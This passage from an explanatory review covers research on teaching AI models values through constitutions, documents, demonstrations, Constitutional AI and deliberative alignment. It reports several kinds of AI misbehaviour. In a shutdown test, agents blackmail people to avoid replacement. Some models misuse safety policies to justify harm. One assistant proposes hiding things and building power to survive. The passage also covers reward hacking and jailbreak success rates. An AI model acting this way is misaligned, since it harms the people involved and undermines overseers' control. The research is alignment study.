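Bayes' rule suggests why this could work. The cheese conversations fit both values equally well, so they don't change the odds between the two. The documents come earlier and can change those starting odds. On this view, a statement of principle makes one explanation more plausible, while a set of examples teaches the model to act.

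However, reading about American values might make a model more pro-American whatever it later learns about cheese. To test whether documents and demonstrations really work together, Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and calculated

T(both) − T(demonstrations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how often the model shows the value. Suppose a model picks the affordable option 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 60% after the documents, 55% after the cheese conversations and 80% after both. If the two effects simply added up, the last figure would be 65%, so the combination contributes an extra 15 percentage points.

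With six models and two values, there were twelve such results, ranging from about −4 to +20 points. Six were clearly above zero, a seventh was borderline, and the other five could have been chance. The Llama model gained 16 points for America and nothing for affordability. After reading about America, three of the six models were more pro-American without the cheese conversations than with them. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, which may explain part of the difference from the original experiment. Still, the effect looks much less dependable than that experiment suggested.

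### From ordinary conversations to the shutdown test

Li and colleagues also tried the method on the agentic misalignment evaluation, in which an AI agent can prevent its own replacement by doing harm. They wrote a constitution about self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist thought about impermanence. Each demonstration was a single exchange, without tools or emails, in which the assistant answered a user in line with the constitution.

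| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None on this constitution | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations that include written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that training on both documents and demonstrations works far better than training on either alone. Their results clearly support this for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, demonstrations with reasoning produced most of the improvement on their own, and as the number of demonstrations approached 80,000, the model trained without documents matched the one trained with them. In that case, the main benefit of the documents was that the model needed less data. With documents, a model needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result, depending on the model and on whether the demonstrations included reasoning.

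The transfer was far in format, since the models went from short conversations to long tasks with tools, but nearer in subject, because the constitution dealt with the same temptation as the test. The result therefore doesn't show that a constitution about honesty in general would have prevented blackmail.

### Bare rules, reasons and more rules

A developer writing a constitution has to decide how much of it should be rules and how much should be reasons. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes Anthropic's constitution, which says that rules are predictable and easy to check but "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgement can adapt to new ones. The opposing view is that values are too vague to restrain a model and that a longer list of explicit rules would cover more situations.

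Li and colleagues tested both ideas with three constitutions built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules. The second also explained the values behind each rule. The third split each rule into many narrower ones and was as long as the second. They made documents and demonstrations from each constitution, keeping the amount of training text equal, and ran the shutdown test again.

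Both additions reduced harmful actions compared with the rules alone. They differed most clearly in what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. For example, an agent might treat a rule about protecting the company as requiring it to stop the executive who plans to replace it.

| Constitution | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
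| Five bare rules | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with narrower rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Knowing the reason for a rule probably helps here because it rules out interpretations that the wording allows. If the apprentice knows only that she must "never mislead customers about their cars", she could tell herself that keeping quiet about a scratch misleads nobody. She can't easily tell herself that if she also knows the rule exists because customers cannot inspect the work themselves. A narrower rule about scratches would stop her too, but it wouldn't cover a missing bolt.

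This is the most direct evidence on whether reasons help a model apply a principle, because the rules and the amount of text stayed the same. But the experiment doesn't completely separate reasons from examples, because the demonstrations came from the same constitutions as the documents and included written reasoning. A model could have learned the reasons from either.

### Documents and stories about good AIs

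Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude was falling back on science fiction in the shutdown test, and they also used document training to counter this. One piece of evidence was a test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Researchers had a model write stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution. The stories were obviously fictional, and the researchers did not tell the model to mention blackmail or anything like the tests. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on general conversations, significantly reduced harmful actions. Training on a larger set that combined stories with documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

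Mixing the stories with the team's other documents reduced blackmail and other harmful actions by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories narrated the AI's thoughts as it set a boundary or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Such a story demonstrates a behavior and gives the reasons for it, so the result supports examples as much as principles. The team doesn't know whether the characters' inner life mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

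Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled more of their constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions, and that better answers went with less blackmail. This suggests the models did more than memorise the text. To test whether the improvement would survive reinforcement learning, they rewarded harmless behaviour in four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on the documents. Those three stayed ahead throughout, and the team concluded that documents, good conversations and reinforcement learning each added to the benefits of the others.

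The reinforcement learning rewarded the same sort of conduct as the documents described, so the result shows that the documents' effect survives further safety training, but not that it would survive training that rewards the opposite conduct. The team acknowledges a similar limit, saying that its methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if training rewarded cheating.

### When 2% of the demonstrations disagree

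Baines and colleagues tested what happens when later training does conflict with the values in the documents. In their invented world, an AI clerk decides which ship's crew gets a trading job. The charter first requires a crew to qualify, for example by being skilled enough for the job. Among qualified crews, it favours the one with the fewest jobs so far this year, and it has several more rules for breaking ties. It never mentions money. A clerk could instead pick the cheapest crew.

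Most of the demonstrations were ambiguous, because both approaches gave the same answer. In one, a three-sailor, five-day job has a difficulty of 4. Of the five crews available, only Kest has enough skill. Kest charges 40 coins to set out, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for a speciality, so its price is

40 + (20 × 3 × 5) + 65 = 405

The next cheapest crew charges 510. The assistant chooses Kest without giving a reason, so the model cannot learn whether the choice was based on the charter or the price.

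The researchers trained each copy of a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, on either 190 million tokens about the charter, the same amount about clerks who maximise profit, or ordinary text. They then trained each copy on 8,192 demonstrations. In some versions, 164 of these (2%) clearly favoured one approach. The table shows the share of later decisions that followed the charter when doing so meant passing over the cheapest crew.

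| Documents about | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Nothing relevant | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Maximising profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the demonstrations were ambiguous, the documents largely determined what the model did, much as in the cheese experiment. But after 164 demonstrations that contradicted the charter, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 13% of the time, down from 90%. The documents still had some effect, since the model trained on no relevant documents fell to 5%. Documents about profit had a stronger effect in the face of contrary demonstrations. After 164 demonstrations in favour of the charter, the model trained on them followed the charter only half as often as the model trained on no relevant documents.

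A sensible learner might react as the model did, although Baines and colleagues call the effect of the documents brittle. Suppose the apprentice reads a handbook that puts honesty before profit, then hears a hundred phone calls. In 98 of them, the honest answer is also the profitable one. In the other two, honesty would cost the garage money, and the owner lies. She has good reason to conclude that the garage doesn't follow its handbook, because only those two calls tested it. Similarly, the charter and profit called for different answers only in the model's 164 contrary demonstrations, and all of those favoured profit.

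The result is still a problem for developers, who can't guarantee that every example in a large training set is sound. The few bad examples are also likely to come from cases where good conduct means giving something up. The model trained on contrary demonstrations followed the charter less and less as the crew that the charter favoured became more expensive, whereas the model trained only on ambiguous demonstrations kept following it.

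Talking to the models would not have revealed the change. The model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time did about equally well on a quiz about the charter's rules. They recited the charter equally often when asked how they would choose a crew, and were about equally likely to say they put rules before profit.

The documents also had less effect when reinforcement learning replaced demonstrations. The researchers gave another model, Gemma 4, ambiguous tasks and rewarded correct answers. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, reading about the charter beforehand raised its rate of following the charter by only 8 percentage points. When it could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

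The shutdown test gave a milder version of the same result. Baines and colleagues reproduced the low rates of harmful action that Li and colleagues had reported, then replaced some of the demonstrations with ones that violated the constitution. When 2% of the demonstrations violated it, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful action rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents. The documents gave substantial protection at that level, but when 20% of the demonstrations were bad, the model behaved as it had before any of this training.

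### Rules without demonstrations

Developers hope documents will cover situations that nobody thought to demonstrate. To test this, Baines and colleagues taught the whole charter through documents but demonstrated only five of the seven rules that decide between crews. The other two were a limit of three jobs a week and a tie-break in favour of crews that had been passed over more often. This time the demonstrations clearly favoured the charter.

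Every model learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, whether or not it had been trained on documents about the charter. The documents raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two rules from 19% to 53%, but raised the rate for a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, only from 26% to 37%.

Some of that benefit came from examples inside the documents. About half of the documents contained a worked example that applied the rules to a particular case, while others only described the practice and its purpose. In one, a memo corrects a clerk who gave a job to a crew called Foxstar. Four crews had each done 14 jobs that year and waited 18 days, so the job should have gone to the crew that had been passed over most often. That was Pearltide, which had been passed over four times, compared with twice for Foxstar.

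The models followed the two missing rules less often when the researchers replaced the worked cases for those rules with the same amount of description. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the worked cases for all the rules and gave a smaller Gemma model ambiguous demonstrations.

| Documents | Decisions that followed the charter |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 22% |
| Descriptions and worked cases | 65% |
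| Descriptions only | 37% |

Descriptions alone supplied 15 of the 43 percentage points that the documents added. This fits the experiments in which people used a stated principle better when they also had cases to compare. It also weakens the idea that document training teaches by principle, since much of its effect can come from examples in another format.

Baines and colleagues were surprised by a result with "Python 4", an invented programming language with rules such as ending each line with two semicolons. The models read descriptions of eight rules and saw demonstrations of four. As training went on, they used the demonstrated rules more and the other four less. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of the undemonstrated rules fell from 75% to 50%. This may be because the demonstrated problems could be solved without those rules. A model that sees hundreds of correct programs without a certain feature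 may learn to leave it out.

A garage could make the same mistake. If its handbook covers damage, prices and delays, but the apprentice only hears the owner being honest about damage, she may conclude from his silence on prices and delays that those pages don't matter.

### Stating a value before acting on it

Google DeepMind also found that models learned about traits before they reliably showed them. It asked models abstract questions, such as which three values are important, and scored how well their answers matched the traits it was trying to teach. Documents taught this sort of knowledge much better than conversations did. But the first models trained on documents could name the traits without reliably showing them in conversation, similar to people's inert knowledge, which they can recall but don't apply. The documents changed behaviour as well only after the team improved them.

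A larger experiment had a mostly negative result. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens). The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice and colleagues had found that training models on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs made them behave accordingly. Each document described an AI that faced a high-stakes choice, took the good option and had reasons for avoiding the bad one. A second copy of the model was trained on documents about AIs that took the bad option, and a third was trained on neither set. All three then had reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

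On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were small. In more realistic conversations, the two trained on documents mostly did about equally well. The model trained on documents about good AIs did better on the blackmail test, but the one trained on documents about bad AIs came out ahead on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. When the models worked as agents, average scores did not differ significantly.

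OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make questions of good and bad conduct more noticeable to a model, which could help it learn from later training. If so, the documents' subject mattered more than what the AIs in them chose to do. The researchers left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, so they could not test the finding by Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues that documents make such training work better.

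The advantage of training on documents can also disappear when later training doesn't oppose the values. *Alignment midtraining for animals* compared training on about 2,500 documents that presented concern for animals as part of good decision-making with training on a similar number of questions and compassionate answers. On new dilemmas about animals, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the model trained on answers scored 40%. The documents also made the model more compassionate towards people, though they never mentioned humans. But after further training on 5,000 ordinary conversations unrelated to animals, the models scored 52.2% and 51.7% respectively.

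The first gap overstates the advantage of documents, because the model trained on them learned from about 5.1 million tokens on the subject and the other from only 0.19 million. The experiment also used a single small model. It does show how quickly a value can fade when nothing in later training requires it.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the models were trained on after the documents. The best results came from Li and colleagues, who followed the documents with demonstrations of the same values, and Kutasov and colleagues, who used either a small set of general conversations or training that rewarded harmless behaviour. The effects were weak or short-lived after long training on unrelated tasks, as at OpenAI, or after a few demonstrations of the opposite value. A developer should therefore expect documents to strengthen good training more than to make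 up for bad training.

The documents also differed. Li and colleagues' documents explained the principles the model was supposed to follow, while OpenAI's told stories about fictional AIs in dangerous situations. OpenAI says it did not test documents about a model's own constitution. The use of fiction can't fully explain the different results, because Kutasov and colleagues also used fictional stories about AIs, and those helped. But many of their stories were about everyday conversations and narrated the character's thinking at length. Nobody has yet put Li and colleagues' documents and OpenAI's through the same later training, which would show how much the content matters.

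In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) propose another difference: documents can create a new association in a model more easily than they can break an old one. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model passes the checks on a task without doing the task. Models that learn to cheat this way on programming problems often start to misbehave elsewhere, presumably because pretraining has linked cheating with bad character. Jose and Stastny tried to break the link with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. They then rewarded the model for cheating.

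After training on the documents, the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on them. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Adding a sentence to the training instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this case did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

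Jose and Stastny then tried instead to create a link that the model did not already have, between reward hacking and judging acts by their consequences. They wrote about 19,000 documents in which reward hackers judge acts this way. After the model trained on them learned to cheat, it gave many more answers based on consequences, even though the training tasks were only about programming.

This distinction fits the cheese experiment, since no model starts out linking cream cheese with patriotism, and it helps explain why researchers like such odd examples. The constitutions in *It's Just a Small Weapon* include a rule about preferred cheeses to track how strongly the model follows the constitutions. The model already partly followed the rules about honesty and harm before this training, so the effect of training on those rules is harder to see. A method that works well for cheese may therefore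 work less well for a value already covered extensively in the model's earlier training data.

The distinction does not fit all the results. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail, which they attribute to expectations from science fiction, so they seem to have weakened an old association. The charter was entirely new to the models, yet 164 demonstrations were enough to override it. Jose and Stastny tested one model and one kind of cheating, and they acknowledge that they can't say exactly what makes an association hard to change. They may also have used too few documents, since 200 million tokens is very little compared with the text used in pretraining.

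The companies may also have better methods than outside researchers can copy. Baines and colleagues based theirs on published descriptions and say that developers probably have more effective ones. Such details could matter a lot, since their documents with worked cases had almost three times the effect of those without. Anthropic could settle part of the question by repeating its reinforcement learning with a small share of tasks that reward the wrong conduct, then testing both what the model does and what it says about its constitution.

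## Training AI by critique and revision against principles

In document training, a model trains on text that states its principles. A developer can instead leave the principles out of that text and use them to correct the model's answers. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 as Constitutional AI.

### From a harmful answer to a training example

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with almost anything. They gave it about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In one, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's first answer recommends an app for doing this.

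The researchers then asked the model to identify how its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. It replied that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Next, they told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the new answer, the model advised the user against the hacking because it would invade the neighbour's privacy and could lead to legal trouble.

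Each principle in this constitution was a pair of instructions like these, one for the critique and one for the revision. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and picked one at random for each of the four rounds per prompt. The first round usually removed most of the harm. They then trained a pretrained model on the users' prompts and the revised answers, without the instructions or critiques, along with ordinary helpful answers.

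The model is therefore trained on a question about wifi and a good answer, but not on any principle. This stage is demonstration training, so the model has to infer the value from the examples. How much it can infer depends on what the revision includes. The wifi answer mentions privacy and the law. "I can't help with that" would have satisfied the same principle but taught the model much less.

### Choosing the better of two answers

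In the second stage, the trained model writes two answers to each prompt. Another model reads both, along with a randomly chosen principle, such as one favouring what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probability it gives to each answer becomes a label. Bai and colleagues combined these labels with human judgements of helpfulness to train a *preference model*, which gives every answer a score s. The gap between two scores determines how likely answer A is to be the better one:

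P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant on these scores, so the principle reaches it only as a number.

Overconfident labels at this stage made assistants' responses more extreme. Larger models judged answers better when they reasoned first, but they then tended to give one answer a probability close to 100%. A 99% label pushes the two answers' scores 4.6 points apart. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting these labels to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the gap to about 0.4 points. With too much training, assistants also became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts.

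Crowdworkers judged the final assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the workers who gave those earlier labels had rewarded evasive answers, while the workers in the final test were told to prefer answers that explained their objections.

### One principle or many

A constitution can list particular faults or state one broad aim. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They wrote four principles against each of five traits, including a stated desire for power and a stated desire for self-preservation, and trained a preference model on judgements made using those principles. They trained a second preference model on the same questions and answers, but replaced the principles with nine ways of asking which answer is best for humanity.

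The general principle did nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits. It did worst on "self-identity", an AI's insistence on defining itself. On that trait, the model using the general principle favoured the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. A specific principle avoids the problem by naming the trait. The general principle was also effective only in the largest model they tried, with 175 billion parameters.

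They then used reinforcement learning to train assistants with different preference models. When asked what it would do if others wanted to take away something essential to its survival, an assistant trained with the original principles about harm suggested hiding the thing and building up its power. Given the same question, an assistant trained with the general principle said it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive.

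This looks like a success for the general principle in a case the original list had missed, but the general preference model had also learned from about 98,000 questions about traits of this kind, which may explain the success equally well. Crowdworkers' judgments of harmlessness are better evidence of transfer. The general preference model had no labels for ordinary harmful requests, yet crowdworkers found the assistant trained with it nearly as harmless as the one whose preference model had learned from such requests.

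A developer who uses a general principle gives up some control over what it means. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's interpretation of "good for humanity" will depend on culture, language and era, and that the assistant may fail in unpredictable ways. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias is difficult to detect before people use the model. The manager who told his supervisor to share out weekend shifts "fairly" had the same difficulty, but he was dealing with one person and could have asked her how she understood the word.

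### Why the second look matters

Kutasov and colleagues used a later version of this method to make the advice conversations that reduced harmful actions in the shutdown test to about 1%. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%, compared with 22% for a model with none of this training. Without an earlier step that improved the users' questions, the rate was only 2%. Claude had part of the constitution in its instructions when it wrote the first answers, but training on them unrevised barely improved the model's result on the test.

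A stronger critic can't explain this result, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the answers, rewrote them and then learned from them. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites work suggesting that many gains from AI feedback do come from using a critic much more capable than the model it trains.

Google DeepMind also considers critique and rewriting the most important stage to get right, and advises developers on a budget to save their best model for it. Its team found that rewriting a bad answer from scratch can give a better result than a single attempt by the same model. The team suggests that judging may be easier than writing, because a writer can't tell which choices were good until the answer is written. The team did not report results without this stage, so the figures from Kutasov and colleagues are stronger evidence.

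A model may not need to write a critique before revising its answer. Bai and colleagues tried asking for revisions without critiques. Small models' revisions were more harmful this way, but large models did about equally well. The critiques they inspected were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

### Training a model to reason from its rules

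OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) says that in Constitutional AI, knowledge of the rules is "lost to the model". Melody Guan and colleagues developed deliberative alignment to keep that knowledge in the model. They put the relevant safety rules in the instructions of a model that reasons before answering, so that its reasoning cited them. They then deleted the instructions and trained the model on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a grader that could see the rules.

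A model trained this way learns to recall a rule as well as follow it. In OpenAI's example, a user sends a coded message asking for an untraceable way to take payments, so that the police can't find him, and requests a reply in plain text. The model o1 decoded the message, recalled that it should not help people break the law, noticed that the user was trying to trick it, and refused. A model trained only on refusals of ordinary requests might not have recognized that it should refuse the coded one too.

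OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training carried over well to unfamiliar situations. But GPT-4o did not reason before answering, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from knowing the rules.

Models that copy such reasoning don't always act on it. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on safety reasoning written by stronger ones. The small models learned to reason in the same style but still gave some unsafe answers. In many of these cases, the model answered the same prompt safely in more than half of eight attempts. Its internal activity was also closer to that of the original model, before this training, during unsafe answers than during safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang reduced successful attacks by about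 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test, by choosing the answer whose activity differed most from the original model's. The original model's habits also persisted after reinforcement learning. These results fit Kutasov and colleagues' suspicion that a model falls back on its earlier training wherever its safety training is weak.

### Detailed rules or a simple rule with cases

In law, statutes state general rules and precedents show how courts have applied them. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, asked whether precedents would help in deliberative alignment. A rule such as "refuse all cyberattack generation" would stop a model from helping a teacher whose students will attack a practice website he runs, but a precedent can show why that request is different.

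The study trained two small models, one of which reasons before answering, on 500 harmful requests. One version of the training data contained reasoning from a long set of rules, and another contained reasoning from relevant cases and a simple rule, such as to consider social norms and the law. A third version taught the models to refuse in a single fixed sentence. The table shows how often two jailbreaks succeeded, one that repeatedly rewords the request and one that misrepresents it.

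| Training | Llama, reworded | Llama, misrepresented | Deepthought, reworded | Deepthought, misrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 19% | 84% | 49% |
| Fixed refusal | 37% | 9% | 51% | 6% |
| Detailed rules | 38% | 15% | 80% | 40% |
| Simple rule and cases | 30% | 12% | 79% | 31% |
| Simple rule and cases, reinforcement learning | 20% | 8% | 76% | 23% |

The simple rule with cases did better than the detailed rules in every comparison, though one difference was tiny. The fixed refusal often blocked more attacks, but it made the models much less helpful with harmless requests. With reinforcement learning, both models instead answered slightly more harmless requests than before any training.

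Jin and colleagues also tried putting the rules in the prompt without training. The detailed rules made all the models less helpful with harmless requests, possibly because the rules draw attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company. For the Llama models, reasoning from detailed rules in the prompt made both jailbreaks more successful. Reasoning from cases also made them more successful in three of the four tests, but the increases were smaller.

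The study can't show that the cases caused the benefit, because the version with cases also had far fewer rules. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) mentions another study in which simple reasoning gave comparable safety, so shorter rules may explain part of the benefit. Testing this would require trying a simple rule without cases and detailed rules with cases.

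### Learning to criticise

The methods described so far mostly use critiques to improve answers and then discard them. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) trained models on the critiques instead. The model was given a question and an answer, often a wrong one, and learned to write a critique of the answer. GPT-4o wrote 50,000 critiques for this training, mostly of answers to mathematics and science questions.

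Models trained to critique answers scored 4 to 10 percentage points higher on average on new mathematics questions than models trained to imitate answers, even though the tests involved no critiquing. One model averaged 57% after training on critiques, compared with 50% after imitating GPT-4o's own answers and 40% after imitating answers that GPT-4o had checked. Training on shorter critiques still gave 55%, so the length of the critiques explains little of the advantage. Similarly, explained mistakes helped students more than unexplained ones.

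Criticising a wrong answer forces a model to represent what makes it wrong, which may be why it helps. The same could hold for values, but Wang and colleagues studied subjects where most answers are clearly right or wrong. They also found that models did worse when they criticised and revised their own answers during a test, because they missed errors and changed work that was already correct.

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models to draft an answer, criticise it against a list of principles in the prompt, and revise it if necessary. The list changed from one example to the next, so a model had to use it and couldn't do well by learning one fixed set of good answers. In the first phase, each list contained 8 to 15 principles drawn from a pool of 125, such as being friendly or suiting information to the reader's age.

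The models first learned the format from critiques mostly written by GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning then rewarded revisions that improved on the draft. This created an incentive to write a poor draft and fix it, so the researchers also compared each draft with one from the original model and penalised the trained model when its draft was worse.

The researchers then tested the trained models on principles they had not seen in training. In 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, a judge model preferred the trained models' answers to those of models that only had the principles in their instructions. The trained models also won 66.8% to 86.9% of comparisons against models told to critique and revise without this training. The advantage extended to professional principles from medicine and finance, which were further from the training principles because those were about AI assistants in general.

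This training transfers the skill of applying a principle, which is different from holding a value. A hospital and a bank could each give the same model their own principles, and it would try to follow whichever set it was given. Someone could also give it harmful principles. Bell and colleagues tested this and found that the new training did not weaken the models' existing safety training, so the models' own values still had to come from a source other than this training.

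### When the critic misreads a principle

All these methods depend on a model to interpret the principles, and its mistakes can end up in thousands of examples. How much harm the mistakes do depends on how they are distributed. Suppose a critic compares 1,000 pairs of messages to garage customers, picks the more honest message in each pair, and gets 100 wrong. If the errors are random, each kind of message still gets the right label about 90% of the time, and the preference model learns to favour honesty.

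Now suppose the critic takes "never mislead customers" to mean only "say nothing false". It makes the same number of errors, but they all concern faults that the customer didn't ask about. Every label in those cases is wrong, so the assistant learns not to mention such faults. The charter experiment with the AI clerk shows how much damage this could do, since contrary examples overrode the charter when they made up only 2% of the demonstrations.

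The evidence fits this distinction. Wang and colleagues inspected 50 of their critiques and found errors in about 20%, including missed mistakes, correct steps marked wrong and vague explanations, yet training on the critiques worked. A weaker critic reduced the average score from 57% to 52%, which was still better than imitation. The review of reinforcement learning that discusses stronger critics calls AI feedback "low-noise, high-bias", meaning it is consistent even when wrong.

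Kutasov and colleagues encountered a biased judge when they used the preference model from Claude's ordinary training to select the best transcripts of an AI resisting temptation. The selected transcripts worked even less well as training data than those chosen by a model that only checked whether the AI had resisted. The researchers think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations. People can also introduce a consistent bias, as the crowdworkers did when they rewarded evasive answers.

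Using several principles helps a little. Bai and colleagues found that drawing from 16 principles made the preference model more robust than using one, probably because a quirk in the wording of one principle affects only some of the labels. Having more principles would not help if the critic misunderstood them all in the same way.

Developers can also train better critics. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards a critic when its critiques lead to better revisions, and *Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics both to judge answers correctly and to give useful feedback. This works well for mathematics, where an answer key shows whether a revision is better. For values, the judge is usually another model that reads the same principle and may share the critic's mistake.

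A misreading is easier to find when the training data includes the reasoning. If the assistant is trained only on finished messages, the critic's mistake appears as omitted sentences, which nobody would notice from reading a single message. Deliberative alignment includes the reasoning, so a reader might find the line "the customer did not ask, so I need not mention it". A developer can look for the mistake even earlier by testing the critic, before it labels anything, on a few dozen cases with agreed answers, including some in which the customer never asks.

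## Which findings about human learners carry over to AI

Language models often behave like the pupils in psychology experiments. Both can recite a rule without following it, and both tend to do better when taught a principle with examples than when taught either alone. But the same behavior can have different causes in pupils and models, so a remedy that works for pupils may do nothing for a model. Researchers can derive a testable prediction about models from each of the findings on inert knowledge, comparison, expertise reversal and familiar rules.

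### Reciting a value without acting on it

If models acquire inert knowledge, they should be able to state a value and still not act on it. The AI clerk in the charter experiment fits this prediction, since contrary demonstrations changed its choices but not its ability to recite the charter. It is less clear whether the clerk failed for the same reason people do.

Students who had read about the general usually didn't think of him when they saw the tumour problem, but a hint was enough to fix that. Some failures in models look similar. In *Schema for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) call it "schema dormancy" when a model fails to use a way of reasoning that it can use when prompted. They gave seven models questions on science, statistics and finance, each with one solved example. The models usually did better if they first worked out a general plan from the example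 than if they only saw the example and its reasoning. The gain was largest when the example closely resembled the question, so this is evidence about near transfer.

*Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) adapted the tumour experiment for people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Both received two stories and two new problems, and had to match the stories to the problems. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 found many plausible analogies but often chose the wrong one because it relied on surface similarity, which also strongly influences what people remember.

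A model can even make too little use of a statement that is right there in its prompt. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measured how many examples a general statement is worth. The model saw n numbers scattered around a hidden average and had to predict the next one. A sentence in the prompt also indicated roughly where the average lay. If the sentence points to m and is as precise as c examples, the best prediction is

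(cm + nȳ) / (c + n)

where ȳ is the average of the numbers shown. Suppose the sentence points to 510 and is as precise as 36 examples, while four numbers average 550. The best prediction is then 514, because the sentence should count for nine times as much as the numbers.

When they answered without reasoning, all five models got less than a third of the possible benefit from a sentence this precise. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 got about all of it, so reasoning here helps a model roughly as a hint helps a student.

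Reasoning did not help in the same way in the charter experiment, where one model could quote the charter but still chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues can't tell whether the model failed to recall some of the rules or recalled them but didn't follow them. In the second case, it was more like the children who said they should share equally and then didn't, and a hint would not help. A developer could test this by putting the whole charter in the prompt. If the model then followed it, the problem was probably recall. If it still chose the cheapest crew, training had probably taught it to aim for a low price.

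A learner may also have good reason to discount a principle. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the value of a very precise statement about a task with five unknown quantities. If the statement is certainly about the right task, it is worth about 106 examples. If there is a 10% chance that it is about a different task, it is worth fewer than five, because the learner has no way to check. Once the learner has seen 100 examples, the doubtful statement is worth about 84 additional examples, since the ones already seen show whether it applies. This gives developers a reason to include demonstrations in which following the principle requires a sacrifice, because those show that it really applies.

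### Comparing cases

Consultants who described what two deals had in common were more likely to use that shared idea in a negotiation. If this carries over, a model should learn more from comparing cases than from studying the same cases one at a time.

Like people, models have trouble applying a rule they learned from examples to a new setting, a problem that comparing examples helps people overcome. *MIRAGE* (2024) had models work out a rule from examples and then apply it in either the same setting or a different one. They did best in the same setting, even though the rule never changed.

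The best evidence that comparison helps comes from experiments on prompting. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gave models a worked example with each new problem, and the models often copied steps that didn't apply. In one case, the example ruled out certain adjacent pairs. The new problem was about choosing chairs so that no chosen chair had both neighbours chosen, which allows two in a row but not three. The model carried over the restriction on pairs and wrongly ruled out any two chairs in a row.

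The researchers then had models write down how the example and the new problem were alike and different, extract a useful strategy, and solve the problem without seeing the example again. With this method, GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, rose from 34% to 48%. When the researchers hid the example before the final answer but skipped the comparison, two smaller models regained only part of what they had lost. The comparison therefore seems to matter. However, these models compared an example with the problem they had to solve, while the consultants compared two examples.

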